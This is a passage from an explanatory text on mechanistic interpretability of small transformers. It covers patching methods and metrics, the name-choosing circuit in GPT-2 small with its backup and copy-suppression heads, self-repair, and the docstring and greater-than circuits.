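Some researchers create the counterfactual by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. This works for any prompt, but it can put the model into states that never occur with real text. In Zhang and Nanda's normal runs, the three copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the last name preserved this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. After noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of the heads that normally guide this attention, the normal logit difference recovered fully after the swap (1.04, where 1 is normal) but only about halfway after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information about the names.

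Patching can produce an unnatural state even when both prompts are natural, because it combines one component's output from the first prompt with everything else from the second. Closely matched prompts reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### Corrupting a normal run or restoring a corrupted one

The path patching procedure above inserts a counterfactual output into a run on the original prompt, to see what breaks the behaviour. This is called noising, even when no random noise is involved. Denoising inserts an original output into a run on the counterfactual prompt, to see what restores the behaviour. Noising tests whether an output is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. The two methods can pick out different components.

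Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer. In an AND gate, C works only if A and B both supply the right information. In an OR gate, either one is enough.

| Circuit | Components found by noising | Components found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

In the AND gate, corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, and restoring A doesn't bring it back while B is still corrupted. In the OR gate, corrupting only A has no effect because B still works, and if both are corrupted, restoring A is enough to bring the behaviour back.

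In transformers, a head that depends on a match between two pieces of information behaves like an AND gate. Backup heads, which become active when another head fails, make a circuit behave like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these backups usually compensate only in part, citing a study in which they made up for about 70% of the loss. If a researcher corrupted a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference, the head would then seem to add only 0.3.

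If restoring C in a denoising test brings the behaviour back, A and B may still be important, because C's restored output already contains their effects. The same applies to any late component.

Both tests can miss some circuits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote. With five identical voters, corrupting one leaves four correct votes, and restoring one in a corrupted run gives only one correct vote, so neither changes the outcome. Finding the voters requires patching several at a time. Nguyen and colleagues may have encountered something similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the 30 top-ranked heads out of 1,024 recovered nearly all of the logit difference when the model had to choose a premise or a rule, and corrupting them removed most of it. But the heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt mostly had much smaller effects when restored or corrupted,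 even in groups. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads carry overlapping information, so restoring or corrupting only a few of them has little effect.

### Measuring the change

Researchers usually rescale the logit difference so that different prompts are comparable. For denoising, with $L$ as the logit difference in each run, the score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

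which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the behaviour. The score becomes unstable when the two unpatched runs hardly differ. Nguyen and colleagues left out pairs of prompts for which the denominator was below 0.5.

A patch can also score highly by damaging the model. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so that both names get the same logit gives a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, as if it had restored half the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately would show that the wrong name's logit had fallen and the right name's had not risen. Averaging can also hide an effect. If a patch raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this.

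The probability of the right answer has a different weakness, because the same change in a logit can change it by very different amounts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Zhang and Nanda compared the measures by patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the model processes the fact mainly at the subject's last token from the first figure, but not from the second.

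Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring such a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, which here meant a fall of 0.027 or more. They missed one head known to work against the right answer because it scored −0.022. They did find it with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

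KL divergence compares the model's whole output before and after the patch. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the clean run and $Q(t)$ its probability in the patched run, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two outputs are identical, so it registers both harmful and helpful changes, but also changes unrelated to the task. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between "Mary" and "John", yet patching it may change the KL divergence considerably. Both guides favour the logit difference for tracing how a model chooses between two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

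### Can patching activate a dormant route?

A head's output may carry several kinds of information, so some researchers patch only one direction of it. If $v$ is a vector of length one, patching from run A into run B along $v$ replaces B's activation $h_B$ with

$$h_B + \left(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\right) v$$

Researchers often find the direction $v$ by optimising it to change the answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction found this way can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

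Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number $x$ to its output. The hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so only the third passes on the number. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units equally, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the $x = 5$ run, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch produces this output because it uses the variation in the first unit to make the second unit nonzero.

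Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where they searched the neurons of the layer 8 MLP for a direction that carries the positions of the two names. Patching along the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching all the layer's neurons together raised it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In a similar check on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

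Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and argue that these effects reflect how networks distribute information over many units. They argue that the check would also reject the third unit in the small network, which does carry the number. When they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remainder to length one, which the formula above requires. With rescaling, the result is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the check can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary there, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

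Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that reliably shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

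The result for the whole layer seems to be better evidence of what the layer normally does than either percentage. If the layer normally carried the position, replacing all its neurons should have had some effect, unless two signals inside it happened to cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unlikely to occur in as many MLP layers as their argument would require. They also compared the layer's output before and after the patch. The patch produced a strong difference between the two name orders along the direction that guides the copying heads' attention. This difference was opposite to the normal one and outside the layer's usual range.

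## How does GPT-2 small choose the right name?

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to trace the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

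The prompts combine 15 templates with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Each template has two versions, with the right answer as the first name in one and the second name in the other. A model that always copied the first name, like model B earlier, would be right only half the time. GPT-2 small is right 99.3% of the time, so it must use information about which name repeats.

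### The heads that copy a name

Researchers usually write head 6 in layer 9 as 9.6, counting both from zero. Wang and colleagues first used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logit difference at the final "to". They replaced each head's output with its output on sentences that contain three different names. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. No other head had a comparable direct effect.

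On average, the first three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggests that they copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested copying separately from attention by computing what each head would write if it attended only to a name. The calculation takes the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix, and applies the final normalisation and unembedding. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name's logit is among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

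Starting after the first MLP layer makes sense in GPT-2 small because the model relies on that layer's output to represent each token. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the original embeddings from the residual stream just after this layer, and the model's average loss on ordinary text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the heads' copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the heads negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

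We could have identified all five heads from a bar chart of each head's effect, and seen whether each one raises or lowers the model's preference for the correct name. But the chart would not have shown that these heads copy names in general, or why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John".

### What directs the name movers' attention

The name movers' values seemed only to supply the name to copy. Their keys at "Mary" can't encode that "John" is repeated, because "Mary" comes before the second "John". Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the queries at the final "to".

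Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". In the normal run, then, these heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject of the sentence, so the researchers call them S-inhibition heads. These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention from the final "to" on the second "John".

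These heads have much the same role as the tally head in model A. They write at the final position, so each has a bar, but the bars are small compared with those of the name movers. A ranking by direct effect would not distinguish them from the many other heads with small bars, even though the answer depends on them.

### The name or its position?

The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers avoid "John" in two ways. A token signal would identify the repeated name, so the name movers would avoid "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would identify where the repeated name first appeared, so they would avoid that position, whatever name is there. On the original sentence, both signals lead to "Mary".

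To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from prompts in which they had changed one or both signals. The rest of the model still processed the original sentence. For an original sentence with the names Mary, John, John, the table lists the names in each changed prompt in order.

| Names in the other prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
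|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (no change) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Anna, Peter, Peter | Unrelated name | Original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Anna, Peter, Anna | Unrelated name | Reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal alone only halves the logit difference. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The two signals roughly add up. If $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal, then

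$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of about 7% of the normal logit difference. By this estimate, the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the position signal mostly represents the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but they did not work out its exact form. It doesn't seem to represent an absolute position such as "fourth token", because the logit difference hardly changed (from 3.56 to 3.57) when they took the heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the occurrences.

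### Where the signals come from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the position signal gives the position of the first. Some earlier head must therefore write that information at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads read it through value composition. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such earlier heads, in two pairs.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would. By patching the paths into the induction heads' keys at "went", Wang and colleagues found two earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token.

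To check whether these heads play the same roles outside sentences about names, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. The two duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy.

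An induction head normally raises the logit of the token it attends to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, its output seems to indicate the position of the first "John" instead. Both pairs of heads attend to a place that depends on that position, so their outputs could contain it. When Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with ones from prompts with a reversed position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

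So these heads supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The token signal may come directly from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend there.

A bar chart would not have shown this stage, because these heads act at "went" and the second "John", not at the final "to". Removing them one at a time might have shown that they matter, but not that a previous-token head affects an induction head's keys, the induction head affects an S-inhibition head's values, and the S-inhibition head affects a name mover's query.

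Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. They resemble the duplicate-token and induction heads, but their attention is more spread out. With the backup heads described below, the circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
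| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies |

(The abstract on the conference's website, also by Wang and colleagues, says 28 heads.)

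Wang and colleagues' account is incomplete. They did not find out what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads' output comes to work as a pointer. They also did not check from the weights that the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy position information. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

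### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts like "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and the average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

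When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead of "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one only 0.4% of the time, and the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. Adding a sentence therefore did not by itself cause the errors.

The circuit correctly predicted a weakness that wasn't apparent from the model's 99.3% success rate. This is a modest test, though, because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. Any explanation that involves detecting repetition would also suggest trying them. The account doesn't explain why the model still usually gets these prompts right, since the simple procedure would discard both names.

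In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied this with their own prompts, in which the right name appeared two or three times. They ran the circuit on its own by replacing everything outside it with averages, and compared it with the full model. They then traced the circuit again on the new prompts.

| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Original circuit alone | Retraced circuit alone |
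|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it came from because of the way researchers isolate it. Its duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", since no other name repeats in the prompts used to find the circuit. On the new prompts, the averages therefore hide the repetition of "Mary", so it can't interfere with the circuit's choice of name.

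The retraced circuits used the same 26 heads. The only difference was extra connections from the repeated occurrences of "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, 10 for each extra occurrence. With these connections, the isolated circuits became less accurate, as the full model does.

The model still tends to favour "Mary" partly because the S-inhibition heads differ in where they attend. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John". The model also does better when the right name comes first. Nainani and colleagues did not fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. But their results suggest that the heads have the roles Wang and colleagues gave them, and that a procedure that discards every repeated name describes the model well only on the original prompts.

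### Backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues found out why by repeating the first path-patching test without the name movers. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, which had hardly contributed before, now raised the right name's logit. The negative name movers lowered that logit less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it. From the heads not already in the circuit, Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

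They describe their cut-off for this group as arbitrary, and its eight heads vary in behavior. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the first occurrence of the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second occurrence.

Removing heads is usually better evidence of their importance than a bar chart, but here it would have been misleading. The name movers have the largest bars and write most of the answer in the normal run, yet removing all of them has little effect. The backup heads are hard to find with either method, because their bars are small and removing one from the intact model does little while the name movers are still working.

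In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and developed a way to search for backup heads. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads' outputs at their normal values, so that these heads could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is direct evidence that the backup heads' response helps to preserve the answer.

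Their search removed each head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model without the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was in the second model. They scored the ranking by the chance that it placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Their method scored 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Damage to the model does not by itself explain the higher score, because removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

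The 0.94 slightly overstates how well the method works. Wang and colleagues picked the backup heads by their effects after the name movers' removal, so a method that looks for such effects should find them. A better test is to prevent the heads that the method picks from responding. Doing this to its top eight heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, more than doing it to the original eight, which suggests that the original list left out some heads that help. Doing it to eight random heads lowered the difference by 0.27, with a large spread.

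### Negative heads and copy suppression

The negative name movers looked odd because they make the right name less likely. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text and found that it usually does something useful, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

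On sentences like the one about Mary and John, head 10.7 responds the same way when the name movers copy a name, even though that name is correct. A bar chart for this task would show 10.7 making the model worse, but its main function is visible only across a wider range of text.

The weights of head 10.7 support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the 10 it lowers most. To test what the head attends to, McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the predicted token's own key scored highest.

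They then removed everything the head writes directly to the output except copy suppression. For each token the head attends to, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that token's logit, and only if the model was already predicting the token strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

The 76.9% is high for one head across ordinary text, but it depends on how the test is done. Keeping only one of the two restrictions also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, so part of the figure may not be specific to copy suppression. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the directions of the predicted tokens, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after allowing for related words and adjusting the scores for each token. The head's query evidently also reads other information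 from the residual stream.

Copy suppression explains part of how the model compensates when the name movers are removed. Without the name movers' output, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

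The backup heads respond differently. The name movers' output makes them attend less to the name that the name movers have copied. Without that output, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues expected the backup heads to detect the copied name from its unembedding direction, but removing this direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most of the backup heads. Something else in that output must reduce their attention to the name, but it is not clear what.

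It is also unclear why models develop negative heads. They may reduce overconfidence, since removing 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They may instead correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or offset a side effect of GPT-2's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which tends to make it predict the current token again. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so this side effect can't be the whole explanation.

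### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output from other prompts, and measured how later layers' direct effects on the predicted token changed. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the predicted token's logit, lowered it less.

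GPT-2 small shows the same two responses. Its backup heads contribute more, and its negative heads suppress less. In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads in models from several families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

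Some of this repair doesn't involve any other component. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by $S$, which is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to some smaller $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If no later component responds, and the replacement output has no direct effect, removing a head with direct effect $d$ changes a logit $\ell$ by

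$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor falls enough to make $S/S'$ equal 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide.

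As with the bars, the divisor matters much less for the gap between two names. If we replace the 15 with a difference of 3, the same numbers give a change of −0.45, so the divisor hides almost nothing. In line with this, when Gong and colleagues fixed the divisors at their normal values, the backup heads' effects still grew about 80% as much.

MLP neurons also help with the repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of it, mostly by lowering the correct token's logit less than usual, but which neurons did this varied from prompt to prompt. When they removed one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. So there is no fixed set of backup neurons to add to the circuit.

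Larger models may repair less of this kind of damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the two-name task in six sizes of Pythia model. They removed heads that copy the right name until the direct contribution to the logit difference had fallen by 0.5. The rest of the network made up for slightly more than this loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but in the 12-billion-parameter model the logit difference still fell by about 0.38.

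Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the small model, copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1, so it can recover a lot when these heads stop suppressing. In the large model they lower it by only about 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models build up too strong a preference for the answer in their middle layers and then correct it, while larger models don't need this correction. They found that the preference peaks in the middle layers of the four smaller models but not the two largest. They haven't tested whether this peak causes copy suppression to develop.

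Backup heads still matter in the 12-billion-parameter model. In another test, removing copying heads with a combined contribution of 0.85 lowered its logit difference by 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues prevented the main backup heads from responding, the drop grew to 0.88. The heads outside the copying and copy-suppression groups had together added only 0.07 to the logit difference. Some of them may have responded in opposite directions and largely cancelled each other out, which would make backup heads harder to find in large models.

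These results seem to conflict with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model with 7 billion parameters, but they removed whole layers instead of selected heads, tested factual recall, and measured a single logit, which is more sensitive to normalisation. The decline with size has only been shown for copying names under similar damage.

### Why would a model have backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training of GPT-2 small on the two-name task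 increased self-repair for head 9.9. It suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but it tests neither explanation.

McGrath and colleagues offer the related conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can cope with the loss. They have no direct evidence for it.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss an idea they call speculative, that many heads can do the same job and whichever comes first usually does it. In this view, each layer improves on the current guess at the next token. A head that copies the name also writes a signal that the job is done, and if that signal is missing, a later head copies the name instead. Backup heads would then be ordinary name movers in later positions.

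Two of Rushing and Nanda's observations fit this idea. Some backup heads copy names in ordinary text even when nothing has been removed, and the backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda also see considerable evidence against the idea. For example, previous-token and induction heads show little sign of being repaired, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a complex circuit that a model could not easily repeat across many layers.

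Some self-repair may also be a by-product of the experiments. Heads are never missing in normal use, and the change in the normalisation divisor shows that a model can compensate for a missing head even if no component has learned to do so. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend keeping the divisor fixed or patching individual paths where possible, and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most.

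## What do other circuits traced in small transformers look like?

Wang and colleagues described the circuit for choosing a name entirely in terms of attention heads, and its last step depends on avoiding a repeated word. Researchers soon traced two other circuits that work differently. One completes the documentation of a Python function by matching information from two places in the text. The other picks a plausible year, and its MLP layers perform the central step.

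### Completing a docstring

A docstring is a piece of text that documents a Python function. In one common style, each argument gets its own line, starting with `:param`, in the same order as in the function's definition. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced how a model with four attention layers and no MLP layers continues prompts like this:

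```
def f(page, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The right answer is `files`, which follows `size` in the definition. If the definition didn't include `page`, the model could also get `files` by taking the third argument for the third line, or the first argument that the docstring hasn't mentioned. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure that the model uses line numbers to some extent. They added extra arguments so that only finding the argument after the last documented one would work. This lowered the model's success rate from about 75% to 56%, where chance is 17%.

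They used three counterfactual prompts. One changed the answer in the definition, one changed the other names in the definition, and one changed the names in the docstring. They first patched the whole residual stream at one position between two layers, to find where the answer depended on the changed information at each stage. Before layer 1, the answer depended on information about the definition's `size` at `size` itself. Before layer 2 it depended on that information mainly at the following comma, and before layer 3 at `files`. Patching single heads then showed which heads had moved the information.

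| Head | Writes at | Attends mainly to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `size` in the docstring | The `param` before it | That the previous token was `param` |
| 0.4 | Names in the docstring | The start of the text | Roughly how far into the text the name is |
| 0.5 | Each name | The same name | A transformed version of the name |
| 1.4 | The comma after `size` in the definition | `size` | `size` |
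| 1.4 | The last `param` | `size` in the docstring | `size` |
| 2.0 | `files` in the definition | The comma before it | `size` |
| 3.0, 3.6 | The last `param` | Argument names, especially `files` | `files` |

Heads 3.0 and 3.6, the argument movers, attend to `files` and copy it because their query at the last `param` matches their key at `files`. The query includes the `size` that head 1.4 copied from the docstring, and the key includes the `size` that head 2.0 copied from the comma. The argument movers put only about twice as much attention on `files` as on the other arguments, which fits the model's modest success rate.

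The match uses both query and key composition, whereas an induction head needs only key composition. The definition side also uses value composition, because head 2.0 copies what head 1.4 wrote at the comma.

### One head with two jobs

Head 1.4 appears twice in the table. At the comma it attends to the last few tokens, and at the last `param` it acts as an induction head, attending to the word that followed the previous `param`. To study the difference, Heimersheim and Janiak gave the model short prompts in which the same token came before and after three random words. When the token was `param`, head 1.4 attended to the first of the three words, as an induction head would. When the token was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the tokens just before it. For most ordinary words, it attended only to the start of the text, which they interpret as the head being inactive.

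The current token doesn't fully determine the head's behaviour. When an equals sign replaced the last of the three words, the head acted as an induction head at a comma too. This may help with default values such as `size=None`, where the name is no longer next to the comma. On ordinary code, the head also attends in other ways, such as from one indented line to a more deeply indented one. The label "induction head" would describe only what it does at certain positions, which is a good reason to define the nodes of a circuit as heads at particular positions.

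Head 1.4 also has to choose between `load` and `size` in the docstring, since both follow a `param`. Swapping the position vectors of the two names hardly changed its choice. The positional information comes from head 0.4, which gives most of its attention to the start of the text. Suppose the start token's attention score is always 3 higher than every other token's. It then gets a weight of about 0.50 with 20 other tokens to attend to, but only 0.25 with 60. The head's output therefore changes with position even if its scores don't. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, head 1.4's preference reversed.

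The main patching experiments did not reveal heads 0.2 and 0.4, because all three counterfactuals left the `param` tokens and the order of the lines unchanged. Heimersheim and Janiak found head 0.2 by changing the earlier `param`, and are less confident about its role.

As a final test, Heimersheim and Janiak kept the heads in the table plus head 1.2, which slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to docstring names. They replaced every other head's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt. The model then chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, but two of those seem to matter only when most of the model is disabled. Removing two heads from the full model raised its success rate to 72%, so some heads outside the circuit reduce its accuracy. The test supports the list of heads, but not each connection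 between them. They inferred the kinds of composition from what the heads do, and did not run the model with only those connections intact.

### Choosing a later year

The second circuit completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so it can finish the second year with one two-digit token. Any number above 32 makes sense. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien measured performance by the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. If $s$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit token $y$, the score is

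$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. The probability rises sharply just after the start year and falls 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because wars and dynasties in the training text rarely last longer than that.

For path patching, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. Nearly every end year is later than 01, so a component that receives this input should also raise the probability of invalid years such as 1715. They first patched each component's direct path to the output. The largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP cannot get the start year from an earlier position, so they then looked for the heads that supply it. MLP 9 depends on head 9.1, and MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

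From the last token, these seven heads attend to the start year, "32", and write a vector that raises its logit more than any other token's. The MLP layers take this vector as input and raise the logits of later years instead. Projecting the MLP outputs through the unembedding showed that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after it.

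MLP 8 doesn't show this pattern, because it acts mainly through the later MLPs. For the three MLP layers that can also act through later ones, patching the direct and indirect paths separately lowered performance by different amounts:

| Component | Direct path to the output | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
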